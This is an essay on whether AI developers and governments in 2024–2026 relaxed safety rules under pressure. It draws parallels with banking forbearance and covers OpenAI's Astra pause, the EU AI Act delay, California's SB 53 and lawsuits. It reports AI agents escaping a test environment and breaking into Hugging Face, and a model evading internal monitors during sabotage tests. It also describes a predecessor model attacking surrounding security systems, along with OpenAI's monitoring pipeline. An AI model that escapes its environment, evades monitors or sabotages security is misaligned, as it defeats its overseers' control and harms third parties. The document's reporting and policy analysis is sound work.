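In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. California later sued OpenAI over the break-in. Astra was not involved. Its test results came in early August, and OpenAI announced its conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

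| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Says it cannot rule out that Astra is Critical, and pauses Astra work that doesn't meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Reports a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarts the large run |
| 1 September | Rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
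| 3 September | Releases Astra but restricts access to its most advanced cyber capabilities |

The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. OpenAI held back its largest run for longer while it did smaller-scale training and looked for more evidence that its models would behave as intended.

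OpenAI previously monitored only some of the training and testing in which its models used tools. Under the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

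OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered. Unlike a two-week pause, monitoring continues to use resources for as long as the company keeps the system running.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Among other things, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, but OpenAI planned to extend this access later through a programme for people who defend computer systems.

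### Did the framework make OpenAI slow down?

The first argument that OpenAI's commitment held is the timing. OpenAI acted when it could not rule out a Critical rating, more than three weeks before it was sure. It could have kept testing quietly and continued training. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns.

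OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release had slipped by several weeks. OpenAI's rivals did not pause at the same time. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. In its announcements, OpenAI justified releasing Astra by citing the strength of its own safeguards, and it did not invoke the competitor clause.

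But the framework doesn't account for the whole delay. OpenAI began the two-week pause after the Hugging Face break-in, and the spokesperson gave the break-in as the first reason for the late release. A company with no framework might also have stopped to repair its security. The Critical threshold more clearly explains what OpenAI did after 7 August, when the company required monitoring whenever Astra used tools and applied its strictest security controls to all work on the model. The reason the large run stayed on hold until 28 August is less clear, because OpenAI cited both the break-in and the possible Critical rating.

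A sceptic would start with the framework's instruction to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new controls. The 2025 framework sets out detailed security requirements for High models but none for Critical ones, so OpenAI had to write the standard while deciding whether it had met it. It then restarted the large run four days before announcing that Astra was Critical.

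OpenAI's 2023 framework included a very similar hypothetical case. In it, staff forecast that a model will reach a "critical" risk rating for cyberattacks within six months. Training stops until safeguards lower the rating, and an outside auditor confirms this before development continues. In 2026 OpenAI had only days of warning. It said it would work with government agencies and safety organisations to test Astra, but its announcements do not mention any outside approval before the large training run restarted.

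The company was also relying more on monitoring just as monitoring became harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning. When testers asked Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. But Astra seemed less inclined to misbehave than Sol. In one test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task, Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did. These results support OpenAI's claim that Astra was safer than Sol, but a more capable model has to be safer for the risk to stay the same.

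It is also unclear how much influence OpenAI's own specialists had. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company began a pilot in November that gives four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, a role in evaluating its models' alignment and safeguards. The pilot could make future decisions easier to trust, but it began more than two months after Astra's release.

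Both readings are partly right. The threshold led OpenAI to do expensive work it might otherwise have skipped or postponed, but OpenAI decided how much work was enough. Nobody outside OpenAI had to agree before it resumed training or released Astra, whereas a US bank supervisor needs the FDIC's consent to keep a critically undercapitalised bank open.

The episode also tested the framework only briefly, because OpenAI was satisfied with its safeguards within weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* questioned whether the pause would hold under commercial pressure. If the safeguards had taken a year to develop while rivals released similar models, OpenAI would have had a much stronger reason to use its competitor clause or rewrite the rule.

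### The framework OpenAI has yet to replace

In April 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, when Astra was probably at that level, OpenAI said it was still working on the changes, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the old text.

OpenAI's rule was incomplete and needed a Critical standard, although rewriting a rule as it starts to apply looks suspicious after the S&Ls and the accounting changes of 2008. The measures OpenAI announced that August added to its safeguards. The rewrite would be forbearance if it dropped the duty to halt, or made that duty easier to avoid, while OpenAI had models at or near the threshold.

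OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". It described its current safeguards again in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as a separate document for specific regulatory obligations. The April 2025 text, including the competitor clause, therefore seems to remain in force.

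OpenAI has also begun to argue for rules that would bind its rivals. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post by its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who want all developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing agreed capability limits. They argue that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, and say that OpenAI's own pause hurt its competitive position. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, an area where OpenAI found Astra weaker than its predecessor. The proposal does not specify where the limit would be or what a developer would have to do to pass.

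## AI laws delayed, narrowed and enforced, 2024 to 2026

Only a government can impose a rule that binds every developer at once, like the one OpenAI's leaders have proposed, and governments can yield to pressure too. Legislators can weaken a bill before they pass it, or pass it and then postpone the date when companies must comply. Officials can also fail to enforce a law when a company breaks it.

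Weakening a bill can be competition in laxity if legislators fear losing an industry to another state or country, but it isn't forbearance, because no company was subject to the stricter version. Postponing a law looks more like forbearance if companies are about to miss the deadline. Leaving a law unenforced is closest to what American supervisors did with insolvent S&Ls. It is also the hardest for outsiders to detect, because agencies seldom announce a decision to do nothing.

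### The European Union postpones part of the AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. Companies had until 2 August 2026 to meet most of its requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets credit. The Act requires companies to manage the risks of these systems, document how they work and make sure people can oversee them.

The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June 2026, and the EU published the amendment on 24 July, nine days before the deadline. The law firm Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* describes this timing as the very last minute. This was the first formal amendment to the AI Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

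| Rule | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission can fine those developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

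The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The Act sets broad requirements, and the standards are meant to turn them into procedures a company can follow. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have the standards and guidelines before the duties began. The Commission also wanted to reduce the burden on companies, as part of a wider effort to make European business more competitive.

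The timing resembles forbearance, because many companies could not have been sure of complying on 2 August. But the EU took eight months to pass the AI amendment, whereas in October 2008 the accounting board skipped its usual consultation and let banks backdate the change. The EU's delay is also visible to everyone, and it doesn't let companies that aren't ready report that they are.

The delay also gives frontier developers little relief. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns that it isn't a broad pause on AI regulation. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models still have to test them, reduce the serious risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The amendment also gives the AI Office, the part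 of the Commission that supervises these models, a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### The case for postponing an unready rule

A company that has to comply before the standards exist must guess what they will require. If compliance costs 100 and there is an even chance that the standard will force the company to redo half the work, its expected cost is 125. The extra 25 may add very little safety if each company guesses differently and inspectors have no agreed way to check the results. Small companies suffer most, since they can't spread the cost of lawyers and engineers over many products.

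But the delay makes people who apply for jobs or loans wait another 16 months for protection. It also puts companies that prepared on time at a disadvantage and makes the next deadline less credible. Suppose preparing early costs a company 100, preparing in a rush costs 150, and a further postponement would let it spend nothing for now. If the company expects that postponement with probability *p*, waiting costs it 150 × (1 − *p*) on average, which is less than 100 whenever *p* is above one third. If enough companies reason this way, few will be ready in December 2027, and legislators will have a good reason to postpone again. In Kydland and Prescott's example, people build on the flood plain for much the same reason.

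The missing standards are the better of the EU's two reasons for the delay, because work on them continues and everyone will be able to see whether they are ready in time. The other reason, a wish to reduce burdens, has no clear end point. If the EU postpones the duties again after the standards are ready, the first reason will look much weaker in hindsight.

### California's vetoed bill and its replacement

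California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Developers would also have needed a way to turn off the models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

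Exactly a year later Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Required by the state | Chosen by the developer |
| Ability to turn models off | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Required every year from 2026 | Not required |
| State body to oversee developers | New Board of Frontier Models | None, but an existing emergency office receives reports |

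In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only large, expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", and that it ignored how people would use the models. He also warned against curtailing innovation and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he agreed the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and thought California might have to act alone if Congress didn't.

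Newsom's objection to regulating models by size can't fully explain the veto, because SB 53 also applies only to very large models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties cover only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Newsom did have new evidence by 2025, including a report on frontier AI that he had commissioned. Still, the clearest difference between the two bills is that SB 53 required much less of developers. The industry had opposed the first bill, and Newsom was openly proud that the industry was based in California, so fear of losing business to other places may have contributed to the veto, though he doesn't say so directly in his veto message.

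Legislators also narrowed SB 53 before it passed. An earlier version analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee included yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law has none. Legislators did make the definition of a catastrophe stricter. The earlier version defined it as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the law counts death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

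No developer was yet subject to a state rule on catastrophic risk, so none of this was forbearance. But it determined what California could enforce when the incidents of 2026 occurred.

### What SB 53 makes binding

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with its own safety framework (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). The framework must explain how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of models it uses internally. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

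The developer can also change the framework. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no standard for the justification and gives no official the power to reject it.

Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model that can carry out cyberattacks until outside testers approve its safeguards. On 1 March a model turns out to have that ability, and the testers aren't satisfied. If the developer releases the model on 2 March with the promise still in place, it breaks the law. But it seems to comply if it deletes the promise on 1 March, releases the model the next day, and publishes the new framework and its reasons for the change by 31 March. It would still have to summarise its risk assessments when it released the model, and couldn't mislead anyone about them.

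SB 53 therefore prohibits developers from quietly breaking a promise but lets them withdraw it. Having to explain a withdrawal in public may make a developer reconsider, but it did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment in February 2026, a month after the law took effect. The law also gives developers a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one.

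### The complaints about OpenAI's frameworks

The first public complaint came within weeks. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated High for cyberattacks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that OpenAI had released the model without the special safeguards its framework called for at that level, which were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety work.

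OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were needed only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. But the company admitted that it had no definitive test of that ability and relied on indirect ones. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

It is hard to settle who was right about the wording, but the timing counts against OpenAI, which clarified the rule in the safety report for the first model that the rule might have held back. A developer that can interpret its own framework can avoid the 30-day procedure for changing it.

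The Midas Project made a second complaint in September. OpenAI had promised in May, in the Frontier Governance Framework it uses to comply with SB 53, to assess each new model and put it in one of three tiers for each of four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released the preview and full versions of GPT-5.6, as well as Astra, without publishing any tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

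OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. But that framework has no category for loss of control, the danger that received the most news coverage that summer.

This complaint is stronger than the first, because anyone can check whether a safety report contains a tier. The possible penalty is small, though. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, so three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law required companies to do little more than "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

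California does not appear to have announced a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. That doesn't prove the state was lenient, since such cases take time and the attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By the autumn the office was also preparing a much larger case.

### California sues OpenAI

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September into the break-in at Hugging Face. On 30 September he served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

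The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable. It says OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in an environment they could escape from, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that they were escaping. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face got in touch. The state also accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies and misleading the public about its precautions.

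The dispute is partly about what OpenAI disclosed. The company told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The public count may have made the company look safer than it was, as a weak bank's accounts can. The two numbers might also be based on different definitions of an incident, which a court would have to sort out.

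OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Other developers have had incidents, so his complaint about selective enforcement is fair, but it is a poor defence of OpenAI's own testing.

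The state is suing under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. It wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. It is also seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants, OpenAI and its parent foundation, for each violation of the competition law. Those penalties would total $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as separate violations, or $5 billion if it counted a million misled customers. An order to change practices could matter more than either sum, because OpenAI can rewrite its own framework but not a court order.

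### Federal pressure in both directions

While California prepared to enforce its law, some in Washington tried to override it. In July 2025 the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws. That November, 36 state attorneys general opposed a similar provision proposed for a defence bill, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress left the provision out, and in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

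A single national law would spare developers the expense of following fifty different sets of rules, as its supporters argue. But if it overrides state laws without putting much in their place, developers will have fewer rules than before.

The same administration became stricter about new models in mid-2026. Trump had scrapped a Biden-era requirement for developers to share safety test results with the government. After Amazon reported a way around the safeguards on an Anthropic model, the government put export controls on Anthropic. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI then negotiated with several agencies, which sometimes disagreed with one another, and got the government's go-ahead before releasing their most powerful models widely.

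The process was officially voluntary, and the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. But a company that has just seen a rival placed under export controls has good reason to wait for approval it doesn't legally need. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the process "very productive". Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, complained of "far too much confusion" about how it worked.

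This tightening happened under pressure, so it is a counterexample to the idea that officials always relax rules in a crisis. But it was fragile, partly because the government and the companies had not agreed on how serious a flaw had to be to justify action. Officials could therefore be harsh with one developer and lenient with the next without changing any rule. The agency best placed to do the testing, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also had a budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the center needed $84 million a year to carry out its part of Trump's AI plan.

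Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by early October companies were beginning to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework set out by Trump, while official investigations of them grew. In one of these investigations, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported that month in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The commission was using its long-standing power to act against unfair or deceptive practices, much as California did.

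Anthropic was by then fighting the Pentagon in court, so some people may suspect that federal scrutiny of the company has more to do with politics than safety. But the commission was also interested in OpenAI, which makes politics a less complete explanation.

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill

In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. The bill would require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk, and would set standards for those evaluators. It would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53.

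On 16 October, Politico published Anthropic's own draft AI safety bill, which the company had been circulating to legislators. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that developers could pay their own evaluators, provided the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

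Critics objected most to two features. The first was that evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The OCC and the OTS had a similar reason to be lenient, because some banks could choose between them.

The other was the role of the court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm its developer and users. Calvin noted that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft put the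 burden on the official who wants to block a model, whereas the 1991 banking law requires an official who wants to keep a critically undercapitalised bank open to justify the delay in writing.

Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved. The government had put export controls on it and labelled it a supply-chain risk, and could also use a power to block dangerous models to punish a company that displeased the president. Hashim accepts that this history shaped the draft, and says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, escaped models and automated AI research. But fear of arbitrary officials doesn't explain why evaluators should certify themselves, or why the department could never set standards for what counts as safe.

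After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections. The draft shows a developer that publicly asks for strict rules proposing a weaker version of them in private, although it was never law and so relaxed no rules.

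### How the incidents changed the pressure

Most of the loosening came before the summer of 2026. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, California's legislators dropped the audit requirement from its successor in 2025, and the Commission proposed its delay that November. These decisions all came before the break-in at Hugging Face, so it can't have caused them.

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, most of the pressure was for greater strictness. Fifteen states demanded answers from the company, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, published by the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office. Four days before California sued, a group of nonprofits asked a court for an injunction against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*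 (2026) cites an intrusion into an Australian government health database and a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic's draft bill is the main exception, and the reaction to it suggests how much attitudes had changed since the veto.

Bank supervisors were most lenient while losses were still hidden and closing a bank would have revealed them. The US Congress tightened the rules in 1989 and 1991, after the losses became public. The AI incidents were public from the start or soon after, and an attorney general who sues over one isn't admitting to an earlier mistake. Suing also costs the state less than closing a large bank. Officials would find it harder to stay strict if a judge ordered a leading developer to halt its training, since that would hurt investors, customers and a government worried about foreign competitors all at once.

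## How far the banking lessons apply to AI

In most of these cases, a bank or an AI developer was already near a limit when someone relaxed it.

| Case | Was a firm near the limit? | Who relaxed the rule? | Main reason given | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US S&Ls, 1980–89 | Yes | Bank Board and Congress | Losses would vanish when interest rates fell | Rates fell, but the bill exceeded $150 billion |
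| US savings and farm banks, 1982–87 | Yes | Congress and supervisors | The shock was temporary | Most survived, at low cost |
| US lenders to developing countries, 1982–89 | Yes | Supervisors | Strictness would cause a panic | Banks survived, debtor countries suffered |
| Japan, 1990–2003 | Yes | Finance ministry and its successor | Land prices would recover | Panic in 1997, years of zombie lending |
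| Accounting rules, 2008–09 | Yes | Accounting boards, under political pressure | Panic prices and rivals' easier rules | Weak banks looked stronger |
| IndyMac, 2008 | Yes | A regional director of the OTS | Only paperwork was missing | Failed nine weeks later |
| EU market-risk rules, 2024–26 | No | European Commission | Other countries had not applied them | Relief until the end of 2029 |
| OpenAI's competitor clause, 2025 | Yes, for biology | OpenAI | One company's restraint may achieve little | Not used when Astra was released |
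| Anthropic's pause commitment, 2026 | Possibly | Anthropic | Rivals would not stop | Voluntary delay nine months later |
| EU AI Act, 2026 | Many firms were unready | EU legislators | Technical standards were late | Main duties start 16 months late |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | No rule was in force | The governor | The bill covered the wrong models | A weaker law a year later |

### What recurs

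The people in charge usually changed how they measured a firm before they changed the limit it had to meet. Japan kept its capital minimums but let banks count expected tax savings toward them. In 2008 and 2009 the accounting boards changed which losses counted. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released the first model it covered, and OpenAI clarified an ambiguous safeguard in the safety report for the first model it might have held back. The S&Ls are a partial exception, because the Bank Board cut required capital in 1980 and loosened the accounting rules a year later. Changing the measurement is tempting because the firm then passes and nobody has to defend an exemption.

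Exceptions were often written into the rules in advance. EU law already allowed the Commission to postpone the market-risk rules by up to two years if other countries fell behind, and the Commission used the full two years. Anthropic and OpenAI both included exceptions tied to competitors' actions in their frameworks, but there is no sign that either company has used one. Anthropic instead rewrote its policy, which a company can do without meeting the conditions attached to an exception.

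The reason given for relaxing a rule was usually partly true. Interest rates did fall after 1982, and the EU's technical standards were late. So a better test of the relief is whether it went further than the reason required. The savings banks had to retire their certificates once they were profitable, whereas S&Ls could spread goodwill over 40 years. Anthropic was probably right that no company can yet defend its models against the most capable states. But a company that can't build the required security can still stop training, which was the purpose of the pause commitment. Anthropic's case for dropping that commitment therefore depends on what rivals would have done.

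The people who relaxed the rule did not bear most of the later losses in any of these cases. AI developers bear a larger share than bank supervisors do, because an accident can bring lawsuits and drive customers away, but they can't lose more than the company is worth.

### Differences that make AI commitments easier to weaken

Suppose a developer is worth 400 and a pause would cost it 6. Releasing its model now has a 1% chance of causing harm of 2,000, so the expected harm to the world is 20. The developer can lose at most 400, so its own expected loss is 4, which is less than the 6 it would lose by pausing. In the earlier bank example's terms, its *q* is 0.2. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) similarly argues that lawsuits deter a company less if it could never pay for the catastrophe.

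A bank supervisor also has a low *q*, but the rule it relaxes applies to someone else. The bank has to ask the supervisor, and the request may leave a record that an inspector general can read later, as the calls about IndyMac did. An AI developer can relax its own promise without anyone's agreement. It can also tighten its rules without waiting for a legislature, as OpenAI did when it extended its monitoring in August 2026, but nothing obliges it to keep the stricter rules.

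Contested tests make a weakened commitment harder to spot. A bank with capital of 3.9% is below a 4% minimum, and an official who ignores this does so knowingly. METR's estimate of how much AI progress had sped up was just short of Anthropic's threshold, a doubling. If two defensible methods give 1.9 times and 2.1 times, a developer can honestly choose the lower one. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Models outgrow the tests, published results often omit the margin of error, and a model can change after certification.

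Uncertainty can also make developers stricter. OpenAI restricted work on Astra because it couldn't rule out a Critical rating, and Anthropic had applied its ASL-3 safeguards for a similar reason. If developers kept to it, a rule that applies as soon as they can't show that a model is safe would take effect earlier than one triggered by a recorded loss.

AI also lacks a closure procedure. When the FDIC closes a bank, it usually finds a buyer for the deposits, and customers can soon use their accounts again. No official has a comparable way to take over a developer, keep its older models running for customers and stop the dangerous work. The US government's nearest attempt was to put export controls on two Anthropic models, which it lifted after 18 days, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). Officials who have only blunt tools are likely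 to hesitate to use them. But a developer survives a short pause, so ordering one should take less courage than closing a bank.

### Differences that cut both ways

Bank losses accumulate, and the total for the S&Ls helped persuade Congress to tighten the rules. A severe AI accident might come without a series of smaller ones, and a clean record is weak evidence that it won't. If each release had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a developer would still have an 82% chance of completing 20 releases without one. With a 0.1% chance per release, that figure would be 98%. Twenty safe releases therefore reveal little about which of these risks a developer poses, even though one is ten times the other, and they make money spent on caution look wasted.

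The break-in at Hugging Face was a smaller warning, and developers and officials became stricter after it. But it was a warning about agents that escape from tests, and it is much weaker evidence about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

In another way, the lack of a growing loss makes AI commitments easier to restore. A bank supervisor who waits may have a bigger loss to reveal each year. A developer that has released a risky model without causing harm has no loss to hide and can be strict about the next one. Being strict later doesn't help with models whose weights anyone can download, since the developer can't recall them.

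Bank supervisors also face foreign competition, but they at least have the Basel Committee's common standards. AI has no equivalent, although 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI in September 2026. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that American models' lead over foreign ones had shrunk from 12 to 18 months to between four and six, according to Just Security. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants every developer to wait would use up a third to three-quarters of that lead if foreign developers kept advancing at the same pace.

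American developers might not lose ground to Chinese companies by delaying a release. Their lead is shrinking partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. Suppose a Chinese company needs four months to copy an American model. If the release slips by three months, so does the copy, and the lead stays the same. Competition from foreign rivals is therefore a weaker excuse for haste the more those rivals depend on copying. But they may need access to only one leading model, so the delay works only if all the leading American developers wait. Waiting also wouldn't slow what Chinese companies discover for themselves.

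### Six banking safeguards applied to AI

Preset triggers would require specific steps when an AI system's test results cross a threshold, as prompt corrective action does when a bank's capital falls below set levels. For example, a developer might have to let in outside testers once it could no longer rule out a dangerous capability, and stop training if its safeguards then failed. Safety frameworks already contain thresholds, but each developer can change its own, whereas a bank supervisor can't lower a capital threshold for a single bank.

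A trigger based on test scores could also come as late as one based on reported capital. The GAO wanted bank supervisors to add other warning signs. For AI, one might be the number of times agents escape from a test. Someone other than the developer would have to count the escapes, since OpenAI publicly reported far fewer such incidents than it disclosed to investigators.

Some outside measurement already exists. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements to test models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A later executive order called for a voluntary 30-day government review. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models, but it wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

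Failing banks closed more than a year sooner when stricter examiners had checked their loans, which is good evidence for outside measurement. But those examiners could make a bank record a loss, whereas AI companies grant testers access at their own discretion, one release at a time, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. A tester who needs the company's goodwill to see the next model has a reason to be lenient with the current one. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that companies must also have a duty to fix what testers find.

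Elon Musk has suggested that leading American and Chinese companies test each other's models. A rival has no reason to be lenient, but it would gain from exaggerating faults and copying what it sees.

Signed exceptions make a named person responsible for leniency. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks already specify who can approve an exception, but those people act for a company that gains from going ahead. An AI equivalent of the FDIC's consent would require someone outside the company to sign and the reasons to be published. Even that might not prevent many exceptions in a panic. In March 2023, all the officials whose approval was needed agreed within a weekend to protect SVB's large depositors.

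AI accidents don't trigger a compulsory review like the one an inspector general must write after an expensive bank failure. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may reveal what went wrong at Hugging Face, but a lawsuit is slow and covers only what the state alleges. Near misses would also have to trigger a review, because one held after the worst kind of failure might come too late. A dollar threshold wouldn't work, since an agent could escape without causing any financial loss. Thomas warns that near misses are hard to define in law while the technology keeps changing.

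A backstop is the hardest of these safeguards to transfer to AI. It would have to cover the revenue a developer gives up during a pause and the competitive position it loses to rivals. No government has offered to pay for this, and paying would reward a company for building something dangerous. Sweden reduced that problem by making bank owners share the loss. Private insurers are unlikely to cover the loss instead. Thomas notes that private nuclear insurers, even pooled together, offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner.

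A joint pause could partly replace compensation. Suppose a six-week pause costs a developer 10 units, 8 of which are business lost to rivals. If the rivals pause too, the cost drops to 2 without any compensation. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as saying it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. The pauses would still have to be verified, and public money could help with that. The self-regulator for American brokers has a budget of $1.3 billion, more than 80 times that of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

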